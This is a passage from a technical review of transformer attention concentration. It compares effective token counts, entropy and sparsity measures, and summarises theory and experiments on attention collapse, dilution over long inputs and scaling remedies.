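Like N2/T, normalised entropy depends on length as well as concentration. If a head always spreads its attention evenly over 10 tokens, its normalised entropy is 1 when those are the only visible tokens, 0.5 when there are 100, and 0.25 when there are 10,000.

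The Gini index has a different weakness. When a head spreads its attention evenly over k of T tokens, the index is 1 − k/T, so even attention to 301 of 1,000 tokens gives 0.699. The head that puts 0.7 on one token has exactly the same index, though its effective count is 2.04 rather than 301. Someone looking for heads that focus on one or two tokens therefore could not use the Gini index to tell these two apart.

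### Six criteria for a measure of sparsity

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six criteria, four from the economics of inequality and two from earlier work on signals. Each criterion describes a change to a list of non-negative numbers and how a measure of concentration should respond. The last two columns of the table apply the criteria to N2 and N2/T, both of which fall as concentration rises.

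| Criterion | Change | Concentration should | N2 | N2/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some weight from a larger entry to a smaller one, keeping their order | Fall | Meets | Meets |
| Scaling | Multiply every entry by the same positive number | Stay the same | Meets | Meets |
| Rising Tide | Add the same positive number to every entry | Fall | Meets | Meets |
| Cloning | Append a copy of the whole list | Stay the same | Fails: the count doubles | Meets |
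| Bill Gates | Keep raising one entry that is already large enough | Rise | Meets | Meets |
| Babies | Append an entry of zero | Rise | Fails: the count stays the same | Meets |

Only the Gini index met all six criteria in Hurley and Rickard's comparison. Hoyer's measure met all but cloning. Hurley and Rickard conceded that cloning is an arguable requirement for some applications, and noted that both measures meet every criterion when the number of entries is fixed.

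N2 satisfies Robin Hood because it rises as the weights become more even, and it satisfies Scaling when written with the squared L1 norm. It also satisfies Rising Tide, because N2 = T/(1 + CV²) and adding a positive constant to every weight raises the mean without changing the standard deviation, so CV falls and N2 rises. For attention weights, adding a constant and then renormalizing them to sum to 1 is equivalent to mixing in some uniform attention.

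Hurley and Rickard's own table, however, lists the L2 norm over the L1 norm, which is 1/√N2, as failing Rising Tide. This seems to be an algebra slip in their proof. Going from (1, 3, 5) to (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires, and the argument from CV covers every other case. The table is also inconsistent, because it lists Hoyer's measure as meeting Rising Tide, and at a fixed length that measure is an increasing function of the same ratio.

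Some measures outside the fifteen that Hurley and Rickard tested also meet all six criteria, as the Gini index does. Diao and colleagues proved this for their PQ Index, a rescaled ratio of two norms. With the L1 and L2 norms, the PQ Index equals 1 − √(N2/T), so N2/T meets the criteria too, as does Nq/T at every finite order above 0, including N1/T. Hurley and Rickard list two forms of Shannon entropy as failing all six, but that result does not apply to N1. One form uses squared entries and the other skips the normalisation, and both rise as the entries become more even, whereas a measure of sparsity should fall.

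### Should a count of tokens survive cloning?

Hurley and Rickard defend cloning mainly by arguing that a measure of a distribution's sparsity should converge as one draws more numbers from it. When they drew increasingly large sets from a Poisson distribution, the Gini index, Hoyer's measure and a measure based on kurtosis each converged. N2 would keep growing in proportion to the size of the set.

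That growth is correct for a count of tokens. If one head attends equally to 3 of 10 tokens and another to 6 of 20, the second head uses twice as many tokens. N2 should also fail the Babies criterion, because a count shouldn't change when the input gains a token that receives no attention. These are the only two criteria N2 fails, and no count of tokens could meet them. N2/T meets both because it measures a share of the tokens.

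A better argument against doubling concerns content rather than length. Suppose every token in an input appears twice, with the same logit and value vector each time. The softmax halves each weight and N2 doubles, but the head's output stays the same. If the purpose is to count distinct pieces of information, the copies should not count twice. Dividing by T is a poor remedy, because adding irrelevant tokens to the input would then also change the result.

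Ecologists face the same problem with closely related species. Leinster and Cobbold proposed a family of diversity measures in 2012 that takes similarity into account. Each pair of species i and j gets a similarity Z_ij, which, as *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) explains, runs from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) derives the measure from the ordinary order-q formula by replacing the identity matrix, in which every species resembles only itself, with a matrix of similarities. At order 2, with attention weights in place of species, the result is

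1 / (sum over all pairs i, j of Z_ij × s_i × s_j)

If all different tokens have similarity 0, this equals N2. If the last two tokens in the four-token example are identical, the sum rises from 0.34375 to 0.375 and the count falls from 2.91 to 2.67, as if they were one token with weight 0.25. If a head splits its attention among a hundred identical tokens, the count is 1 instead of 100. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) interprets the count as the effective number of completely dissimilar species.

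Using this measure for attention requires a choice of similarity. Similarities between value vectors would be closer to what the head uses than word identity, because two occurrences of the same word can have different value vectors. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* describes turning a distance D into a similarity through exp(−uD), but the user has to choose the scaling factor u, and the count depends on that choice. Dot products of value vectors scaled to length 1 don't need u, but they can be negative, so two equally weighted tokens with opposite value vectors would give an infinite count.

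### Participation ratios that count directions

Papers on attention also use "participation ratio" for quantities that do not count tokens. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) puts one head's output vectors from many inputs in a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in different directions. Xu's participation ratio is the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values, scaled to sum to 1. It has the form of N1, not N2, but counts directions instead of tokens. It cannot exceed the number of entries in a head's output vector, however many tokens the head can attend to. Xu reports values near 60 for first-layer heads of Pythia models, a family of open language models, at the start of training. These values do not mean that the heads attend to about 60 tokens.

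*Spectral Geometry of Attention* uses the participation ratio of eigenvalues, which is high for a head that shifts information from each position to the next and low for a head whose queries all attend to the first token. If every query in both heads puts all its attention on one token, N2 is 1 for all of them. The participation ratio differs because it depends on whether different queries attend to different tokens, whereas N2 is computed from one query at a time.

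### How closely entropy and top-mass counts agree in video models

The disagreements above come from constructed examples, and real attention weights could be more regular. In *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked this for Wan2.2, a video generation model. For each query, they computed the attention entropy and the smallest share of keys that holds a chosen amount of attention (the top-mass count divided by T). Within a single head, this share varied by orders of magnitude between queries, but its logarithm rose almost linearly with entropy, with R² between 0.940 and 0.966 in four groups of layers and heads. In HunyuanVideo, another video model, R² was between 0.978 and 0.993.

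Chen and colleagues wanted to skip most of the attention computation, so they used entropy to predict how many keys each query needs. Their rule treats attention as if it were spread evenly over N1 tokens, so covering 90 per cent of it takes about 0.9 × N1 keys. On Wan2.2, the predicted share of keys was off by 4.6 percentage points on average, usually too low, and by more than 11 points for one query in ten. Errors this large can occur even with a high R² on a logarithmic scale. For the head with a weight of 0.7 and a long tail, the rule would keep 14 tokens when 667 are needed.

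The fit is probably good because the attention weights in these models have similar shapes. Chen and colleagues examined 44,400 attention distributions from Wan2.2 and found that standard families such as the lognormal approximate them, although the best family varies between queries. Within a family with a single shape parameter, entropy determines that parameter, which in turn determines the top-mass count.

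If the weights were exactly lognormal, the same reasoning would tie N2 to entropy. Let σ² be the variance of their logarithms. Chen and colleagues derive an entropy of ln T − σ²/2 for large T, so N1/T is exp(−σ²/2). The corresponding calculation for the sum of squares gives N2/T = exp(−σ²), so N2/T = (N1/T)². But N2 is much more sensitive to the few largest weights, where a fitted curve is least reliable. For the head with a weight of 0.7, this formula predicts an N2 of 0.21, below the minimum of 1. Chen and colleagues did not test N2, so their R² values don't directly measure how well the formula predicts it.

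Language models differ from these video models in two ways. In the video models, T is the same for every query because each one can attend to every video token. In a language model, T grows along the text, so attention spread evenly over ten tokens covers a large share of the keys early on and a tiny share later, though its entropy is the same. Many heads in language models also have an attention sink, a token that receives a large weight whatever its content. The sink can largely determine N2, while the other weights determine the top-mass count. If a sink receives 0.7 of the attention and the rest is spread evenly over 10 tokens, N2 is 2.00 and 8 tokens hold 90 per cent of the attention. If the rest is spread over 999 tokens instead, N2 rises only to 2.04, but it takes 667 tokens to hold 90 per cent.

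## What theory predicts as attention parameters grow and inputs lengthen

Training changes the parameters that a head's logits depend on, so the effective count N2 can fall even if the inputs stay the same. In a simplified model, gradient descent keeps enlarging the logits until one token per input has nearly all the attention. But if the logits stay within a fixed range as inputs lengthen, N2 must eventually grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

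### Why gradient descent can select a single token

Tarzanagh and colleagues studied a model with one attention head and one query, which sorts inputs into two classes labelled Y = 1 and Y = −1. The query is a vector p, and the logit of token t is the dot product of p with the token's key k_t. A fixed vector v turns each token x_t into a number, and the model's output is the average of these numbers, weighted by attention:

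f = s₁(v · x₁) + … + s_T(v · x_T)

The sign of f gives the predicted class, and the loss falls as Y × f rises. Gradient descent changes only p. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that training the matrix that produces the keys, instead of p, gives equivalent steps.

The score of a token is Y × (v · x_t), which is what Y × f would be if that token had all the attention. Y × f is therefore an average of the scores, weighted by attention, and it can reach the highest score only if the highest-scoring token gets all the weight. If one token scores 1 and the other 255 score 0, Y × f equals the weight on the token that scores 1.

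A softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly 1, so no finite p minimises the loss. Once p gives the best token the highest logit in every input, increasing the norm of p widens the gap between that logit and the others and brings the loss closer to its limit. The norm of p therefore grows without bound, while its direction converges.

The direction comes from a support-vector problem, named after a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Choose one token in each input, and find the shortest p that satisfies

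p · k_chosen − p · k_t ≥ 1

for every other token t in every input. Among all vectors of a given length, the one pointing in this direction makes the chosen tokens' smallest lead as large as possible.

The smallest lead matters most because a competitor's attention weight, relative to the chosen token's, falls exponentially as the chosen token's lead over it grows. Suppose one direction gives a smallest lead of 1 per unit of length, and another gives 1.2. When p has length 5, the nearest competitor's relative weight is 2.7 times as large in the first direction as in the second. At length 50, it is 22,000 times as large. For a long p, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the nearest competitors, so the best direction is the one that makes the smallest lead as large as possible.

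All this requires separable tokens, meaning that a single p gives the chosen token the highest logit in every input. This is always possible if all labels are 1, each input has a unique best token and the key matrix is invertible, because p can then make every logit equal to the token's score. If the data contains both labels, such a p may not exist, because the best tokens have high values of v · x_t in one class and low values in the other.

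Gradient descent has been proven to make attention find the best token only under narrow conditions. If all the non-optimal tokens in each input have equal scores and the step size is small enough, p grows without limit from any starting point. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that p's direction converges to the globally best one only for a single training input, and they say that this restriction can't be dropped.

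With many inputs and arbitrary scores, their result is local. The chosen tokens only have to score higher than their nearest competitors, the tokens they lead by exactly 1 in the support-vector solution. If p starts long enough and close enough to the direction of that solution, it grows without bound and converges to that direction. A head can therefore end up selecting a token that isn't the best in the input.

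N2 approaches 1 in either case, because lengthening p in a fixed direction multiplies all the logits by a growing factor. But the theorem doesn't give a rate. The gradient for a token's logit is proportional to the token's weight times the difference between its score and the average score, so it nearly vanishes once one token dominates. The leading token's logit advantage then grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of training steps. In the synthetic experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size slowed down for this reason, and a version that rescales each gradient to a fixed length reached a top weight of 1 sooner.

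Tarzanagh and colleagues left open how gradient descent behaves when it trains p and v together, when a head has many queries, and when the tokens are not separable. Their proof also leaves out weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and would stop their length from growing forever. They trained a vision transformer to test whether attention still becomes more concentrated outside the proof's assumptions.

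### How large a lead has to be

Suppose that one token's logit leads all the others by R and that the other T − 1 logits are equal. The leading token's exponential is then e^R times that of each other token, so

N2 = (e^R + T − 1)² / (e^(2R) + T − 1)

The table gives the result for 256 tokens, the number of image patches in the vision-transformer run, and for a much longer input.

| Lead R | Top weight, T = 256 | N2, T = 256 | Top weight, T = 100,000 | N2, T = 100,000 |
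|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 256 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 222 | 0.00007 | 99,959 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 7.3 | 0.0015 | 82,192 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.18 | 30.7 |

With 256 tokens, most of the change in N2 happens between leads of 2 and 5. The leading token gets half the attention when e^R equals T − 1, or at a lead R of 5.5 for 256 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. At that point N2 is just under 4. Beyond it, N2 is about 1 + 2(T − 1)e^(−R), so each further unit of lead divides N2 − 1 by about 2.7.

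Steady growth in the logits can therefore look like a sudden change in N2. The effect of a given lead also depends on the input length. A lead of 5 makes attention fairly concentrated among 256 tokens but has little effect among 100,000.

### Independent Gaussian logits

A single leading token is a special case. Before training, the logits are closer to random numbers, and a common model treats them as draws from a Gaussian distribution. *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (2023) assumes Gaussian queries and keys and interprets the variance of the logits as an implicit temperature. As the variance grows, the weights go from being similar across all tokens to being concentrated on one or a few.

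Suppose the T logits are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The expected value of exp(λz) for such a logit z is exp(λ²σ²/2). If T is large enough for sums to be close to their expected values, the sum of the exponentials is about T exp(σ²/2) and the sum of their squares is about T exp(2σ²). Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives

N2 ≈ T exp(−σ²)

The entropy equals the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials minus the attention-weighted average logit. The logarithm is about ln T + σ²/2. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(z) moves its mean from 0 to σ², so the average logit is about σ². The entropy is therefore ln T − σ²/2, the same as for the lognormal weights in the video models, and

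N1 ≈ T exp(−σ²/2)

For T = 1024 and σ = 1.5, N2 is about 108 and N1 about 332. If σ stays the same, both counts are proportional to T, so doubling the input length doubles them.

As σ grows, the approximation for N2 fails before the one for N1. The expected sum of squared exponentials comes mostly from logits around 2σ standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of T draws is usually no more than about √(2 ln T) standard deviations above it. The approximation for N2 therefore holds only when σ is below half of √(2 ln T), which is 1.86 for 1,024 tokens. The corresponding limit for N1 is 3.72. At σ = 3, for the same 1,024 tokens, the approximation for N2 gives 0.13, which is below the minimum possible value of 1, and the approximation for N1 gives 11.

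Even at σ = 1.5, 108 is only a rough estimate. Half of the expected sum of squares comes from logits more than three standard deviations above the mean, and a set of 1,024 logits contains only 1.4 of these on average. Most sets therefore have a smaller sum than expected, which puts their count above 108, while a few have one very large logit and a much lower count.

In *Attention over noisy examples*, Alemanno (2026) worked out what happens beyond these limits for a model in which the keys are noisy copies of hidden patterns and the query is another noisy copy of one of them. The logits for copies of the same pattern are approximately independent Gaussians with a shared mean, which cancels when their weights are compared. Since the weights on these copies need not sum to 1, Alemanno measures their concentration by dividing their squared L1 norm by their squared L2 norm.

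For small σ, Alemanno's expansion of N2/T begins 1 − σ² when T is large, in agreement with exp(−σ²). When σ passes √(2 ln T), attention "freezes" on a few keys, and for very large T the expected sum of squared weights is

1 − √(2 ln T)/σ

At twice the threshold, this equals one half regardless of the number of tokens. The head also produces different outputs on the two sides of the threshold. When attention is spread over many copies of the right pattern, their noise averages out and the head recovers a pattern it has never seen. When attention is frozen, the head returns the closest stored copy, including its noise.

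### The transition at initialisation

In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) used the same mathematics to ask how large a transformer's query and key weights should be at the start of training. Weights that are too small can cause rank collapse in a deep model, in which all tokens end up with the same vector. Weights that are too large can cause entropy collapse, in which each query attends to a few tokens and training becomes unstable.

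Giorlandino and Goldt set the standard deviation of the initial logits to β√(ln T), where β controls the scale of the query and key weights. The softmax then has the same form as the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida introduced to describe a system with many states of random energy. Their indicator of entropy collapse is the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of squared attention weights, or 1/N2.

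Unlike the states in Derrida's original model, a transformer's logits are correlated, because tokens can have similar vectors. If the vectors are normalised and have an average cosine similarity of ρ, the critical value is

β_c = √(2/(1 − ρ))

For unrelated tokens, ρ is 0 and β_c is √2, which is the freezing threshold √(2 ln T) in different units. As the model's width and T grow without limit, the expected sum of squared weights tends to 0 below β_c and to 1 − β_c/β above it. For unrelated tokens at β = 1.8, the limit is 0.21, equivalent to 4.7 equally weighted tokens.

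A sum of squares near zero means that many tokens share the attention, but they may not share it equally, although Giorlandino and Goldt describe attention below β_c as approximately uniform. In their units, the Gaussian formula becomes N2 ≈ T^(1−β²) for β below β_c/2. The example with 1,024 tokens and σ = 1.5 has β = 0.57, which is well inside the diffuse phase, yet its effective count is only about a tenth of T.

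The sum of squares also determines how similar the tokens become. After one attention layer, the cosine similarity ρ changes to

ρ / ((1 − ρ)/N2 + ρ)

The term with N2 represents the parts of the value vectors that differ between tokens. When a head averages over many tokens, these parts partly cancel, while the shared part remains. In the diffuse phase, 1/N2 tends to 0 and the similarity rises to 1 after a single layer. With β = 1.8, a similarity of 0.1 rises only to 0.39.

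Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can keep tokens distinct in the diffuse phase. They can't fix entropy collapse, because the random initial weights determine which few tokens each query attends to. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore recommend small query and key weights together with strong enough skip connections.

Experiments on TinyStories, a dataset of short, simple stories, tested this by training models to fill in hidden tokens. One set of runs used a single-layer, single-head model and varied only the initial scale of the query and key weights. With small initial weights, attention could diversify across queries during training, and the model learned well. With large ones, attention entropy quickly fell close to zero and the model failed to train effectively.

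The deeper models also behaved as predicted:

| Layers | β | Strength of skip connections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 0.02 | 1.5 and 2.0 | Trained |
| 60 | about 0.02 | 1.0 | Failed (rank collapse) |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 | Failed (entropy collapse) |

The runs with large β used only 12 layers so that rank collapse could not explain the failures. The value of 0.02 is the default in Hugging Face, a widely used software library. For 1,024 tokens it gives an N2 within 0.3 per cent of T, so a model with these settings starts with almost perfectly even attention.

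These runs support the claim that starting with very concentrated attention is harmful, but they are weaker evidence for a threshold at exactly √2. The models were small, each was trained for a single pass over one dataset, and the theory predicts a gradual change at finite lengths. Departures from the theory should begin around β_c/2, where the sum of the exponentials stops having Gaussian fluctuations, and simulations with 1,024 tokens differed from it near the transition. For finite inputs, Giorlandino and Goldt give a non-rigorous estimate of the sum of squares based on the Shannon entropy, but this actually estimates 1/N1. In the 1,024-token example, it would give 1/332 instead of 1/108.

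Their analysis shows that, for long inputs, the gradient of the query and key weights vanishes below β_c while the token vectors keep the regular arrangement they have at initialisation. Small initial weights should therefore hardly learn in that arrangement. But the first updates break it, because the token vectors receive gradients through the skip connections, so the analysis does not also rule out small initial weights.

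The theory describes models in which every token can attend to every other. In a language model that hides later tokens, early positions have few tokens to attend to, so the theory applies approximately to positions late in a long text. It also covers only models at initialisation, where a low N2 results from random weights. In the model of Tarzanagh and colleagues, a low N2 comes from learning which token reduces the loss, so we can't tell from N2 alone whether a low value is due to random weights or learning.

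### Dilution in longer inputs

Suppose that the highest and lowest logits differ by at most D. The sum of the exponentials is then at least T times the smallest one, and the largest exponential is at most e^D times the smallest. The largest attention weight is therefore at most e^D/T. Since the sum of squared weights never exceeds the largest weight,

N2 ≥ T exp(−D)

If D stays fixed, this minimum grows in proportion to T. Any fixed limit on the lengths of the query and key vectors also limits D, so a head with such a limit must spread its attention over more and more tokens as the input grows.

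A slightly longer argument gives a bound almost four times as high. If every exponential x lies between a and b, then (x − a)(b − x) ≥ 0, so x² ≤ (a + b)x − ab. Summing over the tokens and choosing the worst possible total gives

N2 ≥ 4T e^D / (1 + e^D)²

For T = 256 and D = 5, this bound is 6.8, compared with 1.7 from the simpler bound. If one token's logit leads all the others by 5, the effective count is 7.3, so this is close to the most concentrated arrangement the logit range allows.

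The bound is weak when T is much smaller than e^D. With D = 20, e^D is about 485 million, so one token can still receive nearly all the attention in an input of a million tokens. Dilution is certain as T goes to infinity, but whether it affects a real model depends on how far apart the model's logits are at the lengths people use.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, using normalised entropy, H/ln T. They say a method shows "complete dispersion" if this ratio tends to 1 as T grows for every bounded sequence of logits, and prove that softmax does. The result also follows from the bound on N2. The entropy count is never smaller than N2, so H ≥ ln T − D. Therefore H/ln T ≥ 1 − D/ln T, and this lower bound tends to 1.

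Attention weights can disperse completely without becoming uniform, although Vasylenko and colleagues say in their introduction that they necessarily approach a uniform distribution. Suppose 1 per cent of tokens always have a logit 5 above the rest. Those tokens receive 60 per cent of the attention at every length, and N2 stays at 2.8 per cent of T, even though normalised entropy tends to 1. Dilution is a problem mainly when the number of relevant tokens stays fixed while the number of irrelevant ones grows.

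### Making the logits grow with length

A model can counter dilution by multiplying its logits by a factor that grows with T. If one token has a higher logit than the rest, which are all equal, the gap must grow like ln T for that token to keep half the attention. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also finds a critical factor of ln T in a simplified model. With a smaller factor, all tokens collapse to a single direction, and with a larger one, each token attends only to itself. The paper uses this result to justify the logarithmic scaling in Qwen, a family of language models, and YaRN, a method for extending a model's input length.

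The required scaling depends on how the logits are distributed, and it is not always logarithmic. For independent Gaussian logits, a standard deviation proportional to √(ln T) is enough, because the largest logit already rises with the number of draws. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead place random keys on a sphere in d dimensions and find a critical factor proportional to T^(2/(d−1)). As T grows, more keys fall close to the query, so the softmax has to distinguish between keys with increasingly similar scores.

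Every weight tends to zero below this scale, while the closest key receives all the attention above it. At the critical scale, a finite number of nearby keys keep substantial weights, and these weights vary randomly between inputs even in the limit. The power of T matters most in low dimensions. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million multiplies the critical factor by a million on a circle (d = 2) but only by about 1.25 when d = 64. Bruno and colleagues argue that the different scaling laws reflect different arrangements of the competing logits and do not contradict each other.

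A single factor for the whole input has another drawback, because it treats nearby and distant tokens alike. Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025), in *Scale-invariant attention*, compared ranges such as 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000 tokens before the query. They wanted each range to receive roughly the same total attention, and attention to be sparser in the more distant ranges. For the second aim, they computed the entropy H of the attention within a range that starts t tokens back and ends at a fixed multiple of t, and defined two conditions:

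- **Weak scale-invariant sparsity:** the expected entropy grows more slowly than ln t, so H/ln t tends to 0.
- **Strong scale-invariant sparsity:** the expected entropy stays between two positive constants for large t, so the head attends to about the same number of tokens in every range.

Both conditions concern the entropy count N1 = exp(H), which Anson and colleagues treat as the number of attended tokens. With unscaled logits, this count grows in proportion to t. They summarise the weak condition as sublinear growth in the count, but it is stricter. A count that grows like √t is sublinear but fails the condition because its entropy is half of ln t.

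Their method changes each logit according to the token's distance from the query. It multiplies the logit by a and adds m, where

a² = 1 + 2 ln(1 + t/10) and m = −2 ln(1 + t/10)

For a token 10,000 positions back, this means multiplying its logit by 3.85 and subtracting 13.8, so only a token with an unusually high logit gets much attention. If the original logits are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, Anson and colleagues prove that the total attention in each range stays roughly constant. They did not prove that either sparsity condition holds. In simulations, the entropy seemed to grow like √(ln t), which would satisfy the weak condition but not the strong one.

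They trained language models with 162 million parameters on inputs of about 4,000 tokens and tested them on 64,000. With their method, the loss was almost the same at both lengths (3.244 and 3.247). It rose from 3.256 to 3.317 with logarithmic scaling and the same position encoding, and from 3.261 to 5.260 with a standard position encoding and no scaling. They then briefly trained the models to find facts hidden in texts of about 4,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy was 97 per cent with their method and 94 per cent with logarithmic scaling and the same position encoding. Controlling dilution can therefore matter a great deal, although logarithmic scaling alone gives most of the benefit.

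### Attention weights that can be exactly zero

Another remedy is to replace the softmax. Vasylenko and colleagues use α-entmax, which computes the weight of token i as

s_i = max(0, (α − 1)z_i − τ)^(1/(α−1))

where α is greater than 1 and the threshold τ makes the weights sum to 1. Tokens below the threshold get a weight of exactly 0. As α approaches 1, the function becomes the softmax.

For α = 2 and the four logits used earlier (1.386, 0.693, 0 and 0), the threshold is 0.54, the weights are 0.847, 0.153, 0 and 0, and N2 is 1.35. Adding four more tokens with a logit of 0 does not change these values, but with the softmax it raises N2 from 2.91 to 5.54.

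But α-entmax avoids dispersion only if few tokens get nonzero weights. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that if the number of such tokens grows no faster than T^b for some b below 1, the limit of normalised entropy is at most b. If all the logits are equal, α-entmax spreads attention evenly, as softmax does.

Logits spread uniformly between 0 and 1 fall between these cases. With α = 2, about √(2T) tokens pass the threshold, and N2 is about three quarters of that number, so it grows only as √T. For 20,000 tokens, N2 is about 150, compared with about 18,500 for the softmax.

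A fixed α-entmax can also become too selective. The range of Gaussian logits widens slowly as T grows, so the function may discard tokens that a head needs. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head learn how to scale its logits with length. After training on only 64 tokens, their model reached 95.3 per cent accuracy at 65,000 tokens on a synthetic task of recalling associated items. In a language model they trained with 120 million parameters, the heads learned clearly different scaling patterns, and a simple logarithm fitted many of them poorly. A single rule for how N2 should change with length is therefore unlikely to suit every head.

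### Diffuse and condensed attention over many layers

The bound on N2 holds separately at each layer, even if the token vectors keep moving. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* illustrates this with a model that applies the same attention head repeatedly. Each token attends most to tokens with similar vectors, and the update pushes it away from them. The paper classifies attention as diffuse or condensed by the sum of squared weights, averaged over queries. This average is of order 1/T for diffuse attention, while for condensed attention it does not approach zero as T grows.

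When the tokens lie on a circle and the factor multiplying the logits is fixed, the logits have a limited range, so attention is diffuse however the tokens are arranged, whether they settle down, oscillate or move chaotically. Condensation requires the factor to grow like T², the same power that Bruno and colleagues obtain for random keys on a circle. In simulations where the number of dimensions grows with T, condensation appears even with a fixed factor, because the tokens' movement creates large gaps between logits.

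Attention can stay condensed, with a low N2, while the selected tokens keep changing from layer to layer. A token moves away from the few tokens it attends to, which can weaken those connections and lead it to attend to others at the next layer. If all the tokens instead gather in a single cluster, their logits become equal and attention is diffuse.

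## Measurements over the course of training

In theory, the effective count N2 falls as training enlarges a head's logits. Checking this requires measuring the attention weights repeatedly during training.

### A vision transformer on CIFAR-10

Tarzanagh and colleagues tested the prediction on a full vision transformer, which does not meet the assumptions of their max-margin theorems. They trained ViT-base, a standard design with 12 heads per layer, from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Training lasted 400 epochs (passes through the training images) at a fixed learning rate of 0.003.

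The model splits each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, so T is 256. Tarzanagh and colleagues averaged the classification token's attention map over 12 heads and plotted its effective count as a share of T. They also plotted the Frobenius norm of the last layer's key-query matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). As predicted, the share fell as the norm grew. They give no numerical values for either curve, so the run is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

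Tarzanagh and colleagues also show the averaged attention map for one example image. Early in training the weights look random and cover most of the image, and later they concentrate on a few patches with distinctive features. They compare these patches to the optimal tokens of their theory, but only conceptually. The theory defines optimal tokens by their scores, and a patch can look distinctive without having the highest score.

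The run does not establish that the growing norm caused the fall in the count, because any two quantities that change steadily over a single run will be correlated. Multiplying all the logits by a larger factor does lower N2, but the key-query matrix and the token vectors it multiplies also change direction during training. One could separate these effects by shrinking the final matrix to its initial norm, leaving everything else unchanged, and recomputing the count. If the count stayed low, the larger norm would not be the main reason for the fall.

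The curve does not describe single heads either, because the count of an averaged map also falls when heads become more alike. It covers only the classification token's query, in one model trained on one dataset. The patches' queries or a language model could behave differently.

### Synthetic runs

Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained very small models much closer to the theory. Each token consisted of three numbers. The first two formed its key and the third set its score, so they could give any token any score. During training they tracked the length of the query vector p and the average, over inputs, of the largest attention weight. An average of 1 means that every input's attention is on a single token.

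With a constant step size, the length of p levelled off, so the average top weight took longer to reach 1 than it did with gradients rescaled to a fixed length. N2 was not computed for these runs, but the top weight nearly determines it when that weight is close to 1. For example, a top weight of 0.9 puts N2 between about 1.22 and 1.23.

In another run, they trained p together with the vector v that turns tokens into predictions, using three inputs of two tokens each. The average top weight and the average probability of the correct label both rose to 1. Their theorems on joint training describe the best solutions under a limit on the lengths of p and v, but don't cover the path of gradient descent. This run adds a little evidence that gradient descent also leads to these solutions.

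The choice of loss function affects which inputs' attention concentrates first. Suppose the best token scores 1 in one input and 5 in another, and p already approximately selects the best token in each. With a loss that falls linearly as the output improves, the second input's gradient is about five times as large as the first's. With the logistic loss, which flattens out once a prediction is confidently right, the second input's gradient is about an eighth as large as the first's. Two inputs can therefore reach a low effective token count at different times, and an average over inputs hides this.

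### Entropy collapse

Very concentrated attention can also accompany failed training. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked attention entropy in models for images, speech, translation and text. They computed the entropy of each query's weights and then averaged over queries, heads and examples. The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the individual queries' entropy counts N1. If they had averaged the attention maps first, heads that attend to different tokens would have inflated the count.

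Zhai and colleagues trained a well-tuned vision transformer on ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs. Early in training, its loss oscillated just as its attention entropy dipped sharply. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. They call this fall "entropy collapse" and report that it accompanied unstable loss across several tasks and model types.

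They also prove how low the entropy can go for a given size of logits. Let B be the spectral norm of the key-query matrix (the most it can stretch any vector) times the spectral norm of XXᵀ, where the rows of X are the token vectors. The list of logits for any query then has an L2 norm of at most B. Among all lists within this limit, the one with the lowest entropy has a single high logit and T − 1 equal low ones, with a gap between them of

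R = B × √(T/(T − 1))

Writing u for (T − 1)e^(−R), the entropy H of any query's attention weights satisfies

H ≥ ln(1 + u) + R × u/(1 + u)

For large B, this minimum shrinks roughly like T × B × e^(−B), so a modest increase in the weights can remove most of the guaranteed entropy. The extreme case is the single leading token from the earlier table. With 256 tokens, a lead of 5 gives an entropy count of 64 and an N2 of 7.3, while a lead of 10 gives an entropy count of 1.13 and an N2 of 1.02. The entropy count therefore falls later than N2 as the lead grows.

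The bound shows that collapse is possible at ordinary parameter sizes, but not that it will happen. In a model with 768 numbers per token, layer normalisation (which rescales token vectors to a standard size) gives each vector a squared length of about 768. If the key-query matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and the head divides its logits by the usual 8, B is at least 96. The guaranteed entropy is then below 10⁻³⁷. Real heads stay far above this because their logits don't form the worst-case pattern.

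### Keeping the weights under control

To prevent collapse, Zhai and colleagues proposed σReparam, which replaces each weight matrix W with

(γ / spectral norm of W) × W

where γ is a single trainable number that starts at 1. The model can still represent the same functions, but γ alone now sets the matrix's spectral norm. Their reason for this is that popular optimisers such as Adam tend to make updates whose spectral norm grows with the square root of the matrix's width, so the norms of large matrices can grow very fast.

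On ImageNet-1k, the standard model diverged with seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up (a period in which the learning rate rises gradually). With σReparam and no layer normalisation before each block, the model converged with all eight, and its accuracy averaged 81.4 per cent. In a tuned comparison, σReparam reached 82.2 per cent, against 81.8 for a standard recipe.

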